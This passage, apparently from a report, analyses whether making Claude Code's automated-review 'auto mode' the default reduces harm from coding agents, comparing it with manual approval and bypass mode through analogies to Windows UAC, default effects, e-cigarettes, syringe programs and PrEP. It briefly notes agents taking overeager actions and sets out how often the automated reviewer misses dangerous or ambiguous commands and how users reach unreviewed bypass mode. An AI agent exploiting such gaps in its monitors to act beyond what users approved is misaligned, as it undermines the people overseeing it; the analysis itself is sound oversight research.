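Phone makers have both added a middle choice and made the loosest one harder to reach. Apple introduced location access "while using the app" in 2014, and Google added a similar choice to Android in 2019. In 2019 Apple also removed "always" from an app's first prompt, and Google did much the same a year later. If fewer people chose "always" after those later changes, the cause could be the middle choice, the missing button or both. Google's 2019 release is a better test of the middle choice because its prompt let people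 choose "always", the middle choice or refusal. If refusals also fell after that release, some people who would have refused were now sharing their location part of the time, just as a middle setting for agents could draw users away from manual review.

Hospital drug alerts can have a different kind of middle setting, in which the strength of the safeguard varies with the danger. When a doctor orders two medicines that may interact, the ordering system shows a warning, and doctors who see too many warnings start to ignore them. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 alerts at two academic hospitals that used the same source of interaction warnings. Doctors complied with 29% of alerts at the hospital that graded them by severity and 10% at the one that didn't.

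For the most severe interactions, compliance was 100% at the hospital with graded alerts and 34% at the other. The 100% figure is weak evidence about doctors' attention, because the system there blocked those orders. Moderately severe alerts are a better test because doctors could override them, and compliance with those was 29% at the hospital with graded alerts and 10% at the other. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, and doctors were not randomly assigned to them.

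Paterno and colleagues counted responses to alerts, so their study can't show whether grading would get people who had switched a safeguard off to turn it back on. But it suggests a way to reduce interruptions without weakening every check. Claude Code's auto mode is also partly graded, but it makes less use of the middle tier, in which a person still decides.

### Which precedent coding agents resemble

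Windows and Fedora differed most in how many users already had the safeguard off when the middle setting arrived. UAC was off in only about one in eight Windows sessions, while SELinux was off in Fedora unless users turned it on. Claude Code was closer to Windows, with 25% of sessions starting in bypass mode in June. Suppose making auto mode the default moved the other 75% of sessions out of careful manual review. At the same miss rates as before, about 11 of every 25 bypass sessions would also have to switch to auto mode to keep harm from rising. The number needed in practice would be much lower, because many of the sessions outside bypass mode weren't carefully reviewed.

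Auto mode is more like Fedora's targeted policy than Windows 7's middle level in how well it addresses the reason people turned safeguards off. The targeted policy stopped interfering with nearly everything a developer did, while Windows 7's middle level still showed prompts for other companies' programs, which had caused most of the prompts in Vista. Automated review removes nearly all prompts for most users, so a developer who turned off the checks because of constant interruptions has a better reason to use checks again than a Vista user had. Engineers who manage servers may have less reason, because the reviewer is more likely to block their ordinary work, as Fedora's strict policy did.

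## Defaults and prompts that move people between settings

People who choose a middle option want something it offers, but making it the default also reaches people who have never thought about permission modes. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) describes switching to auto mode in June, knowing what it did and accepting the blame if it went wrong. Two months later, new sessions on three of Anthropic's plans began opening in auto mode unless the user had set another mode. People who chose auto mode and people who got it by default may have used quite different settings before, so evidence about one group doesn't tell us much about the other.

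### Why people keep a default

Researchers usually give three reasons why people keep defaults: changing a default takes effort, people read it as a recommendation, and they judge the alternatives against it, so they give a lot of weight to whatever they would lose by switching.

In Claude Code, switching from auto mode to Manual for a single session takes one press of Shift+Tab, while making Manual permanent means changing a saved setting. The default's implied recommendation is a stronger influence than the effort of switching, because Anthropic announced the new default with test results in its favor. Labels may matter too. The manual setting was called "default" until July, when Anthropic renamed it "Manual", about six weeks before auto mode became the actual default. Users may also judge each setting against the one they started with, seeing auto mode as giving up control if they began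 with permission prompts, or Manual as a series of interruptions if they began in auto mode.

*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, roughly enough to raise an option's share from 50% to 77%. Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or the status quo. But the results varied a lot, and in two studies the default backfired.

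*The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) covered many ways of steering people without removing options. The average effect size was 0.43, and defaults were among the strongest methods, at about 0.62. *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected the overall average because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. The corrected average was 0.04, but the evidence was inconclusive for the group of methods that includes defaults.

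DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided publication bias in *RCTs to Scale* by obtaining all the trials that two American "nudge units" had run for government agencies. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the average effect was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. This gap is a good reason to distrust published averages. It doesn't show that defaults are weak, because most of the government trials tested letters, emails and similar messages, and hardly any changed a default.

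When the default permission mode changes, the software moves everyone who has no saved setting to the new one. It is uncertain how many of them then switch back or go on to bypass mode, and we can't estimate that from an average over studies of organ donation and green electricity.

### The lesson from retirement saving

In 1998, a large American company began automatically enrolling new employees in its retirement plan at 3% of pay unless they chose otherwise. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) found that by mid-1999, 86% of the employees hired under the new rule were in the plan, compared with 49% of those hired the year before, who had had longer to join. But about three quarters of the new savers contributed exactly 3%, a rate few earlier employees had chosen. The company added to contributions of up to 6% of pay, so anyone who stayed at 3% but could have afforded 6% gave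 up half of what the company would have added.

A low default can therefore lead some people to save more and others to save less. Suppose that without a default, 50 of 100 employees would save nothing and 50 would save 6%, for an average of 3%. With a 3% default, 40 people from each group stay at 3%, and the other 20 save what they would have saved anyway. Participation rises from 50% to 90%, but the average is still 3%.

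*For Better or for Worse* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2004) examined automatic enrollment in retirement savings plans at three companies. Automatic enrollment raised participation, but it also kept many employees at a low default contribution rate and in a conservative default investment. The two effects on savings roughly cancelled out on average, although far fewer employees were left with no retirement savings. At first, 65% to 87% of new participants kept both defaults. After three years, 40% to 54% still did.

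Choi and colleagues revisited the question in *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), using nine retirement plans and this time accounting for people who left their jobs before they fully owned their employer's contributions, and for people who withdrew their savings when they left. In the long run, automatic enrollment raised saving by only about 0.6% of income. Participation did jump, but the jump was a poor predictor of how much people would end up with. The number of people in auto mode a few weeks after it became the default could be an equally poor predictor of how many will be using bypass mode in two years.

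### Which end the passive users start from

Automatic enrollment in retirement plans gave more protection to employees who did nothing, because they had previously saved nothing. Claude Code's new default had the opposite effect, reducing human checks for users who had been getting manual review without choosing it. Existing bypass users had all taken some deliberate step to turn bypass on, so they are the users a default is least likely to move.

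A new default can still keep new users out of bypass mode. Someone who would have tired of permission prompts after a week may now see so few that they never look for a way to turn them off, much as an employee who would have chosen 6% may never get around to changing the 3% default.

The table uses invented numbers to compare new and existing users. With Manual as the default, 75 of 100 people would use manual review and 25 would use bypass mode. With auto mode as the default, 60 of the 75 manual reviewers would use auto mode instead, in both groups. The auto mode default would also keep 15 of the 25 bypass users out of bypass mode among new users, but only five among existing users. As in the earlier calculations, the miss rates are 5% for careful reviewers, 86.4% for people who approve by habit, 17% for auto mode and 100% for bypass mode.

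| Default and users | Manual review | Auto mode | Bypass mode | Misses per 100 dangerous attempts, careful reviewers | Misses, habitual approvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 75 | 0 | 25 | 28.8 | 89.8 |
| Auto, new users | 15 | 75 | 10 | 23.5 | 35.7 |
| Auto, existing users | 15 | 65 | 20 | 31.8 | 44.0 |

If the reviewers were careful, the same change of default reduces misses among new users and increases them among existing ones. About nine of the 25 bypass users would have to leave bypass mode to offset the added misses from the 60 reviewers. If the reviewers approved by habit, misses fall sharply in both groups, and the number of people who leave bypass mode hardly matters.

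### Who got a question and who got a notice

Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* on 14 August that the change took effect that day. Anthropic notified people on the Pro, Max and Team plans who had never saved a default, and started their new sessions in auto mode. People on these plans who had saved a different default could get a one-time prompt asking whether to switch, and they kept their setting if they declined. Defaults set by Team administrators did not change.

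This protected some choices much better than others, though it seems like a sensible way to respect them. Developers who wanted bypass mode in every session had to save that preference or type it at startup, while those who wanted manual review before August already had it and didn't have to do anything. Someone who had considered the options and stayed with manual review therefore looked the same as someone who had never opened the menu, and both got the notice instead of the question.

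The question also didn't reach all bypass users. According to Anthropic, it goes to people whose personal settings file is set to another mode, and a startup flag overrides both the file and the built-in default. Developers who always launch Claude Code with the flag that skips permissions, and have no mode saved in the file, would stay in bypass mode without being asked, even though they are some of the people a middle option most needs to reach.

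Some answers to the question may also have been accidental. Until 28 August, pressing Enter to send a message could answer it. Anthropic (2026) then changed the question so that it waits until the user has sent or cleared what they are typing.

At first, Enterprise customers and people who pay through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider had to turn auto mode on themselves. Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month, and did so on 28 September, according to the changelog. Interactive terminal and VS Code sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, except in organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law, where they start in Manual. Administrators can set a different default or turn auto mode off.

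On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default the following week in most other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their organizations. Enterprise users might therefore already start in auto mode in Claude Code but still have to approve actions in the other apps.

Employers set defaults too. Garner Health, for example, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. Only a few people may have made that decision, so it isn't evidence that all 550 preferred auto mode.

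### Prompts that switch the setting

Cursor was more aggressive. In June, its approval prompts showed the Auto-review checkbox already ticked, even to people who had chosen Allowlist. Anyone who missed the box and clicked Run to approve one command also switched to Auto-review for all their later work.

A user called this a violation of consent in the forum thread *Run mode not respected*. The user had selected Allowlist and approved one command, and the agent then ran others without asking. The user argued that the box should never start out ticked and that a choice in a chat window shouldn't override the main settings, and warned that companies might stop using Cursor over this.

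Cursor's representative replied that the box was "an intentional nudge" to introduce Auto-review, but conceded that ticking it in advance, and letting one approval change the overall setting, wasn't clear enough about consent. The representative added that Auto-review still checks risky commands and that Cursor remembers if a user unticks the box. This reasonably answers the worry about safety but not the complaint about consent, because the user had already made a choice and Cursor asked them to make it again while they were thinking about something else.

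This design also conflicts with Cursor's own case for automated review. If people stop reading approval prompts carefully, a click on one is very weak evidence that they wanted to change their settings. Similarly, European data protection law doesn't accept pre-ticked boxes as consent to the use of personal data.

On the other hand, the box may have sorted people fairly well. Those who read prompts closely were more likely to notice and untick it, while those who clicked without looking had the least to lose from automated review. The sorting would be imperfect because someone can study a command and still miss the checkbox beside it.

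Since 26 August, Claude Code's prompts for shell commands have included the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode". A plain "yes" still approves only the command, and the longer answer switches only the current session. This option is much clearer than Cursor's box, but it appears only in Manual and acceptEdits modes, so, like the box, it can't move anyone back from bypass mode.

Plan mode also moves people to other settings. When Claude presents a plan, the first answer listed usually approves it and switches to auto mode. If the user launched the session with bypass mode enabled, that answer switches to bypass mode instead. A developer who enabled bypass mode only to have it available may end up in it each time they approve a plan. For that developer, the prompt encourages the switch that a middle option is meant to prevent.

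### Whether bypass mode became harder to reach

If Anthropic restricted bypass mode while it was promoting auto mode, a fall in bypass use could come from the restriction. Windows 7 added a middle default but also made "off" easier to find, which could have increased the use of "off".

*Claude Code Digest* (2026), an unofficial summary of the documentation, makes the most direct claim. It reports that on 24 March, the day auto mode launched, Anthropic removed bypass mode from the list that users cycle through with Shift+Tab. I wouldn't rely on this. Anthropic's changelog lists no such change around that date, although it doesn't list the launch of auto mode either. The digest also describes an administrator's control over bypass mode as new, but the changelog had already mentioned that control on 5 March. The Shift+Tab rule may likewise have existed before 24 March.

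There is somewhat better evidence that bypass mode became more annoying for a while. According to the blog Robo Rhythms, it began asking about protected folders after version 2.1.77, and users found that reinstalling that version stopped the prompts. Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* (2026), a software vendor's guide, dates the end of those prompts to 1 May. If both are right, bypass mode interrupted people more than usual during some of auto mode's first weeks.

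Later changes went in both directions. The table combines dates from Anthropic and Morph.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Likely effect on bypass use |
|---|---|---|
| Until 1 May | Bypass mode asks before changing protected folders | Lower |
| 7 August | Anthropic stops charging Pro, Max and Team users for auto mode's classifier | Lower |
| 1 September | A project's settings files can no longer start a session in bypass mode | Lower |
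| 23 September | Unanswered prompts about dangerous deletions expire after two minutes | Higher, since unattended work no longer waits |
| Late October or early November | Users can turn off those deletion prompts | Higher |
| 16 November | A few more actions need approval in bypass mode | Lower |

The September change to project files is the most likely to mislead. Some sessions that used to start in bypass mode because of a project file now start in Manual. The bypass count would fall even though nobody had decided to leave bypass mode and auto mode had not caused the drop.

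Anthropic could separate some of these effects because it changed the default for different customers at different times. Between 14 August and 28 September, auto mode was the default for Pro, Max and Team users but not for most Enterprise users. Suppose the share of sessions starting in bypass mode fell from 25% to 18% in the first group and from 15% to 13% in the second. The two-point fall in the second group would reflect changes that reached everyone, such as the rule about project files. The other five points in the first group would be a reasonable estimate of the combined effect of the new default and the free classifier.

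This comparison is weaker than a randomized trial because Enterprise administrators may block bypass mode or turn auto mode on early. It would still be far more informative than a single total.

### Protecting the inattentive or retiring manual review

The case for the new default is that it most affects people who never change their settings, and they probably don't read every permission prompt either. If it mainly holds people like that, it replaces poor human review with something better, at least for obviously dangerous commands. Careful reviewers can return to Manual with one keystroke. Average harm would rise only if more than about 85% of the group were careful, the threshold given earlier, and a default seems unlikely to select such a group.

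The opposing argument is that a company has ended manual review for many people who never decided to give it up. They saw one notice, perhaps while trying to start work. New users may not realize that approving each action was once the normal way to use the product. The implied recommendation also covers the production work that Anthropic still advises people to review themselves. Before August, a developer who opened a session on a production server would have been in Manual unless they changed the setting, but now they have to remember to switch to it.

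I find the first argument more convincing about average harm and the second more convincing about consent.

Anthropic can use different defaults in different situations. It already makes an exception for organizations that handle health data. In late September it made auto mode the default for some unattended scripts, then returned them to Manual on 16 October. It could make a similar exception for work on production systems, if Claude Code can recognize those systems reliably.

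Another option is to set no default and ask everyone to choose. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) examined a company that did this with retirement saving. Requiring new employees to choose raised enrollment by 28 percentage points compared with letting them sign up if they wanted to. Some developers would answer by reflex, as they do with other prompts. But the question would reach people who start in bypass mode with a flag and people who had deliberately stayed in manual review, neither of whom saw the question in August. If Anthropic recorded each answer along with the person's previous mode, it could also count directly how many people switched to the middle option from bypass mode and how many from manual review.

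## Harm-reduction trials and population studies

Harm reduction means making a risky behavior less damaging without requiring people to give it up. Drug Policy Facts' *Harm Reduction and Risk Management* traces the idea to early twentieth-century clinics that supplied narcotics to people dependent on them. The modern movement grew in the 1980s, when syringe programs opened across Europe and later the United States as HIV spread, according to Brookings (2024). Supporters expect a safer substitute to draw people away from the most dangerous behavior, while critics worry it will attract people who would otherwise have abstained.

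The two rival views of auto mode resemble those in debates about harm reduction. E-cigarettes are the most useful comparison because researchers have studied both smokers who switch to vaping and non-smokers who take it up. Bypass mode corresponds to smoking, automated review to vaping, and careful manual review, loosely, to doing neither.

### Trials with people who already smoke

Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, regularly updates its summary of the trials. The August 2026 version, *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking*, covers 80 studies of 29,861 adults who smoked. Of every 100 people who use nicotine e-cigarettes to quit, 8 to 10 might stop smoking for at least six months, compared with 6 of every 100 who use nicotine replacement, such as patches or gum, and 5 of every 100 who have counseling alone or no support.

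Cochrane is confident that e-cigarettes help more people quit smoking than nicotine replacement does. It is less certain that they work better than no support, because participants knew which treatment they were getting. By Cochrane's figures, at least 90 of every 100 people who try the best substitute still don't quit. A middle permission setting could likewise be worth offering even if most users who turn safeguards off declined it.

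Hajek, Phillips-Waller, Przulj and colleagues (2019) report a larger difference in *A Randomized Trial of E-Cigarettes versus Nicotine-Replacement Therapy*. They randomly assigned 886 adults at British stop-smoking services to an e-cigarette starter pack or to nicotine replacement products of their choice. Both groups also got weekly counseling. A year later, 18.0% of the e-cigarette group had stayed off cigarettes, compared with 9.9% of the other group.

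Of the 79 people in the e-cigarette group who quit smoking, 63 (80%) were still using e-cigarettes after a year, while only 4 of the 44 quitters in the nicotine-replacement group were still using nicotine replacement. Another nine of those 44 had taken up e-cigarettes on their own, and two of the 79 were using nicotine replacement. That leaves about 14 people in the e-cigarette group and 31 in the other who had given up cigarettes and both substitutes.

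E-cigarettes did better at getting people to stop smoking but worse at getting them off all three products. Auto mode might similarly keep people out of bypass mode without making them careful reviewers, and a company that only wants less bypass use would count that as success.

Another 110 people, a quarter of the e-cigarette group, were vaping after a year but hadn't met the trial's definition of quitting. Some may have stopped smoking late in the year, but others were probably still smoking as well. Similarly, a developer who uses auto mode at work and bypass mode at home would count as a success in a tally of auto mode users.

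The trial also shows that early results can exaggerate how many people quit for good. After four weeks, 43.8% of the e-cigarette group were off cigarettes, more than twice the share who stayed off them for the year. Some of this drop came from people who lost contact with the researchers and were counted as smokers. The e-cigarette group stayed ahead throughout, so an early comparison would still have identified the more effective treatment.

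### Why the trials can't detect new users

Everyone in these quitting trials already smoked, so the trials can't detect teenagers who start vaping but would never have smoked. E-cigarettes could therefore help smokers in every trial and still increase harm across the population. Begh, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic cigarettes and subsequent cigarette smoking in young people*, point out that randomly assigning young non-smokers to vape would be unethical.

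The number of new vapers it would take to cancel the benefit of smokers switching depends on how harmful vaping is. Davis, Friedman and Pesko (2026), in *Restricting Sales of Flavored Nicotine Vaping Products*, cite an average expert estimate that vaping takes away 37% as much healthy life as smoking. By the break-even formula used earlier for permission modes, one smoker switching completely offsets the harm to about 1.7 people who take up vaping and would otherwise have used neither product. If vaping did only 5% of the harm, a figure Public Health England popularized, one switch would offset the harm to 19 new vapers.

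Some new vapers might go on to smoke. At the 37% estimate, if vaping led one in ten of them to become a smoker, each switch would offset the harm from about 1.5 new vapers instead of 1.7. The change is fairly small because, at 37%, most of the harm to new vapers comes from vaping itself.

### Teenagers who vape and later smoke

Non-smokers do take up vaping. *Young people's smoking and vaping behaviour* reports British surveys in which the share of young people who had never smoked but had tried vaping rose from 3.8% of never-smokers in 2020 to 10.9% in 2023. Never-smokers also rose from a third to 57% of those who had tried vaping. Some of them might have smoked if e-cigarettes hadn't existed, but probably not all of them would have.

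It is much harder to establish whether vaping leads young people to smoke cigarettes, as the gateway hypothesis holds. In *Vaping and harm in young people*, Golder, Hartwell and colleagues (2025) examined 21 systematic reviews and found that young people who vape are typically about three times as likely to start smoking as those who don't. The researchers interpret this as support for a causal link.

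The agreement among the reviews is weaker evidence than it looks because many of them include the same studies. Their 323 citations refer to only 90 different studies. Golder and colleagues rated 13 of the 24 reviews on this question, counting reviews of other reviews, critically low in quality and another eight low. They note that the results hardly varied with the quality of the review, but if the underlying studies shared a flaw, every review would be wrong in the same direction.

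The most likely flaw is that the same traits lead people to both vape and smoke, which researchers call common liability. Sun, Mendez and Warner (2021) tested this with American survey data in *Is Adolescent E-Cigarette Use Associated With Subsequent Smoking?* In the most recent wave, they followed 11,560 adolescents who had never smoked. A year later, 9.4% of those who had tried vaping had smoked, compared with 1.9% of the others.

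Sun and colleagues found that the odds of smoking were 4.07 times as high among those who had vaped, after they adjusted for age, family income and similar characteristics. When they also adjusted for friends' and family's tobacco use, openness to smoking, and use of alcohol, marijuana and other tobacco, the ratio fell to 1.35, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance. In three earlier waves, the fully adjusted ratio was about 2 and statistically significant.

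These adjustments could hide part of a gateway effect. Sun and colleagues measured openness to smoking after some of the adolescents had already vaped, so vaping may have caused some of the curiosity about cigarettes that the study adjusted for. Sun and colleagues say their study can't establish whether vaping causes smoking.

About 11% of these adolescents had vaped. If vaping caused the whole gap between 9.4% and 1.9%, it would have led eight or nine of every 1,000 non-smokers to try a cigarette that year. With the adjusted ratio, the number would be roughly two or three. Not everyone who tries a cigarette becomes a smoker. *Association of Electronic Cigarette Use by US Adolescents* looked at continued smoking and found that current vaping added less than two percentage points to the risk, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

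Genetic evidence also supports common liability. Khouja, Wootton and colleagues (2021), in *Association of genetic liability to smoking initiation with e-cigarette use*, scored young British adults on the genetic variants that predict whether someone takes up smoking. The score predicted vaping almost as well as it predicted smoking. It also predicted gambling, as well as conduct problems at age seven, which the children's own smoking could hardly have caused. But 95% of the participants who had vaped had also smoked, so the score may predict vaping partly because smokers use e-cigarettes to quit.

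*Association of initial e-cigarette and other tobacco product use* (Shahab, Beard and Brown, 2020) compared adolescents by the first product they had tried. Those who started with e-cigarettes were less likely to have ever smoked than those who started with other tobacco products. This comparison is better than one with abstainers because both groups had been willing to try a tobacco product.

### How vapers can smoke more while smoking declines

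Population studies mostly count against the idea that e-cigarettes lead young people to smoke. Begh and colleagues found 21 studies that compared youth smoking with the availability of e-cigarettes. In 15, smoking was lower where or when e-cigarettes were easier to get, although the difference was statistically significant in only 12. In four, smoking was higher, significantly so in two, and the other two studies found no association. The more reliable studies were more likely to find that smoking fell. Begh and colleagues still rated the evidence as very uncertain, and the effects were usually only one or two percentage points.

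These results can be true even though vapers are more likely to smoke. Suppose that 10 of 100 teenagers like taking risks. Without e-cigarettes, six of them would smoke, along with one of the other 90. With e-cigarettes, all ten vape and four of them go on to smoke, along with one of the other 90. Vapers are then about 36 times as likely to smoke as non-vapers (40% against 1.1%), but the number of smokers has fallen from seven to five.

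Rates of switching from auto mode to bypass mode could mislead researchers. People in auto mode might switch to bypass mode far more often than people in manual review do, because developers who dislike interruptions chose auto mode. A study that followed only auto mode users would make auto mode look like a gateway to bypass mode, even if it had reduced bypass use overall.

### Cigarette sales when e-cigarettes become harder to buy

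Taxes and sales restrictions make e-cigarettes less attractive in some places but not others, which allows a different test. If e-cigarettes and cigarettes compete, cigarette sales should rise where these measures apply.

*The effects of e-cigarette taxes on e-cigarette prices and tobacco product sales* (2022) used American store records from 2013 to 2019. Stores passed on 90% of the tax to customers. A 1% rise in e-cigarette prices reduced e-cigarette sales by about 2.2% and increased cigarette sales. *Analysis of state portrayals of the risks of e-cigarette use* cites an estimate that 32,400 more adult smokers in Minnesota would have quit without the state's e-cigarette tax.

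Restrictions on flavored e-cigarettes had similar effects. Friedman, Liber and colleagues (2026), in *E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions' Effects on Tobacco Product Sales*, estimate that Americans bought 11 to 15 more cigarettes, over half a pack, for every small e-cigarette pod that went unsold because of the restrictions. The increase included brands that underage smokers favor.

Davis and colleagues found that cigarette sales rose by 9.6% in Canadian provinces that restricted flavors. This finding makes lax tobacco laws a less likely explanation for the American results, because Canada regulates cigarettes more strictly than the United States. But the cigarette analysis compares only nine provinces, and the restrictions began in 2020, when the pandemic was also changing what people bought.

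The restrictions reduced vaping, as intended. *The Effect of E-Cigarette Flavor Bans on Tobacco Use* found that they cut frequent and everyday vaping among American high school students by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Davis and colleagues also describe a study of Americans aged 18 to 29, in which daily vaping fell by 3.6 points but daily smoking rose by 2.2. On those figures, the restrictions improved health only if vaping is more than about 61% as harmful as smoking, and the average expert estimate is well below that.

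Some findings disagree. Davis and colleagues cite a Canadian study in which age limits on e-cigarette sales had no clear effect on smoking overall, because fewer 17- and 18-year-olds started smoking but fewer also quit. Another found that bans on menthol cigarettes reduced vaping, which suggests that people use the two products together. The supporting studies also aren't fully independent, because Friedman and Pesko worked on both sales studies described here and several of the others. Pesko is also a coauthor of Begh and colleagues' review, though he didn't assess his own studies for it.

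All of these studies measure what happens when a substitute becomes less available, which may not be the reverse of what happened when it was introduced. Some people who turn to cigarettes after a flavor ban may have been non-smokers who became dependent on nicotine through vaping. A rise in smoking after the ban would then be partly a result of the earlier sale of e-cigarettes.

Similarly, if Anthropic withdrew auto mode and many of its users moved to bypass mode, that wouldn't prove auto mode had been keeping them out of bypass mode all along. After a year without prompts, people who had once reviewed every action might no longer be willing to.

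### Syringe programs

Syringe programs give sterile needles to people who inject drugs. This makes injecting less likely to spread infection without replacing it, much as a disposable container limits the damage an agent can do in bypass mode.

The evidence on HIV is strong. *The Cost-Effectiveness of HIV/STI Prevention in High-Income Countries with Concentrated Epidemic Settings* cites a review showing that the programs reduce transmission safely and at reasonable cost. Results for hepatitis C are more mixed. An Australian study found that the programs probably prevent many infections, but they seem to have had little effect in the United States.

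The US Surgeon General, quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Harm Reduction Service Programs / Syringe Service Programs / Needle Exchange Programs*, cited ample evidence that syringe programs help people enter drug treatment and stay in it. A program that regularly meets people who inject drugs can also offer them other services. The evidence counts against opponents' fear that free syringes would encourage drug use.

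The main recent challenge is Packham (2022), *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction*, which found that new American programs reduced HIV diagnoses by up to 18.2% but increased deaths involving opioids. These deaths rose most in rural counties and where programs opened after the arrival of fentanyl, an extremely strong synthetic opioid. An earlier version, *Are Syringe Exchange Programs Helpful or Harmful?* (2019), also found more hospital admissions.

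The finding on deaths is hard to interpret because counties don't open syringe programs at random. A county may open one because its drug problem is getting worse, which could itself lead to more deaths. McKenna disputes Packham's conclusion in *Study claiming SSPs increase overdoses overlooks nuances of real world drug environments*. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Syringe Distribution Programs May Help Reduce Opioid Overdose Deaths* reports that the programs are associated with fewer hospital admissions for overdoses, because they also hand out naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses. The reduction in HIV is therefore much better established than the increase in deaths.

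### Preventive medicine for HIV and condom use

Pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, is medicine that people without HIV take to avoid infection. It may be the closest medical parallel to automated review because it works in the background. Condoms, like permission prompts, need attention every time, and people often skip them. Many doctors worried that people taking PrEP would stop using condoms. This would be risk compensation, the response Peltzman had predicted for drivers in safer cars.

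In *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)*, McCormack, Dunn and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 544 gay and bisexual men in England to get PrEP immediately or a year later. The men knew which group they were in, so those on PrEP could take more risks because of it. New HIV infections were 86% lower in the immediate group, at 1.2 per 100 people per year compared with 9.0 in the delayed group. Some men seemed to take more risks, but the groups had similar rates of other sexually transmitted infections.

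The 86% figure already reflects any extra risks the men took. None of the tests of auto mode accounts for such changes in behavior, so their miss rates leave out the volume effect. A comparable trial for coding agents would let people use auto mode however they liked for a year and count the total harm per person.

Behavior changed more when PrEP became widely available. Holt, Lea and colleagues (2018) surveyed gay and bisexual men in Melbourne and Sydney for *Community-level changes in condom use and uptake of HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis*. Among men with casual partners, PrEP use rose from 2% in 2013 to 24% in 2017, while consistent condom use fell from 46% to 31%.

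*Population-level effectiveness of rapid, targeted, high-coverage roll-out of HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis* (Grulich, Guy and colleagues, 2018) reports that HIV diagnoses among men who have sex with men in New South Wales, Australia, fell 25%, from 295 in the year before a large PrEP program to 221 in the year after. More testing and earlier treatment may have contributed to the fall. But only two of the 3,700 men in the program became infected during about 4,100 person-years of follow-up, so PrEP clearly protected the people taking it.

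PrEP doesn't prevent other sexually transmitted infections, so these should rise if users rely on condoms less. Traeger, Cornelisse and colleagues (2019) followed PrEP users in another Australian state and found that these infections rose by 41% after they enrolled. The users also got tested more often, and adjusting for this reduced the increase to 12%. Risk compensation here was real but modest.

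Auto mode has a similar gap, because its classifier mostly doesn't check for security flaws in the extra code that people delegate. A study that counted only deleted files and stolen passwords would miss those flaws.

### The dispute over naloxone laws

Naloxone can save someone who has stopped breathing after an opioid overdose. During the 2000s and 2010s, American states passed laws that made it easier for friends and family to get the drug. In *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, Doleac and Mukherjee (2018) compared states that passed these laws at different times. They found that opioid-related emergency visits and thefts increased after the laws passed, while deaths did not fall overall and rose by 14% in the Midwest.

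Doleac and Mukherjee suggest two explanations. People may take more opioids, or stronger ones, because an overdose has become less dangerous. Naloxone also saves people who then go on using drugs. Only the first is risk compensation. If someone survives one overdose and later has another, emergency visits rise even though nobody has become more reckless.

In *Does Naloxone Availability Increase Opioid Abuse?*, Frank, Humphreys and Pollack (2018) criticized the study. They argued that passing a law is a poor measure of how much naloxone people receive, and that fentanyl was spreading at the same time. Fentanyl reached some regions earlier than others, so it could have made the laws look harmful in the Midwest.

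Other researchers used similar methods and got different results. Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2017), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, found that naloxone access laws reduced opioid deaths by 9% to 11%. Abouk, Pacula and Powell (2019) found that deaths fell where pharmacists could supply naloxone on their own authority, but not under weaker laws. This supports the criticism that the original study grouped together laws with very different effects. Whether naloxone makes people take more risks remains unsettled, and the evidence that any such effect cancels out naloxone's benefit is weak.

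### When a substitute reduced harm

In each successful case, the substitute was much less harmful, reached people already taking the greater risk, and had little appeal to anyone else. The table compares these cases with auto mode.

| Measure | Reduction in harm | Whom it reached | Appeal to others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-cigarettes | Large, but experts disagree on the size | Smokers in trials, anyone in shops | High among young people | More smokers quit; many non-smokers vape |
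| Syringe programs | Large for HIV | People who already inject | Almost none | Less HIV; effect on overdose deaths disputed |
| PrEP | 86% fewer HIV infections | Mostly men at high risk | Some, among condom users | Less HIV and less condom use |
| Auto mode | Large for obvious dangers, small for ambiguous requests | Since August, most users who never chose a mode | High among manual reviewers | Unknown |

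Auto mode is much safer than bypass mode against some dangers but not others. It missed 17% of the real overeager actions in Anthropic's data, compared with 100% in bypass mode. That gap is wider than the one the average expert sees between the harms of vaping and smoking. But auto mode missed 81% of the ambiguous requests in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, so switching from bypass mode would help little there.

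Low-tar cigarettes show how a substitute meant to be safer can fail to reduce harm. Machines measured less tar in their smoke, but people drew on them harder or smoked more of them to get the same nicotine. In 2001 the US National Cancer Institute concluded that changes in cigarette design hadn't benefited public health. Many smokers had switched to low-tar brands out of concern for their health, and some might otherwise have quit. An automated reviewer that did well on a fixed set of test commands could likewise reduce harm less than expected if users responded by giving the agent much riskier work.

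The way Anthropic offers auto mode affects which users it reaches. Hajek and colleagues recruited through services for people who wanted to stop smoking, and the Australian PrEP program enrolled men at high risk of HIV. Anthropic's new default reached people who had never chosen a mode, but Claude Code did not show the question about switching to people who start bypass mode with a flag. Showing it whenever someone used that flag would make the offer much more like recruitment through a stop-smoking service.

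Auto mode clearly fails the condition that a safer option should have little appeal to people who weren't taking the greater risk. Hardly anyone who doesn't inject drugs wants a clean syringe, but nearly everyone who answers permission prompts would like fewer of them. Auto mode is therefore more like e-cigarettes sold in shops, where nonsmokers can also buy them, than e-cigarettes given to smokers in clinics. We should expect many manual reviewers to switch to it, whether or not bypass users do.

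### Where the comparison breaks down

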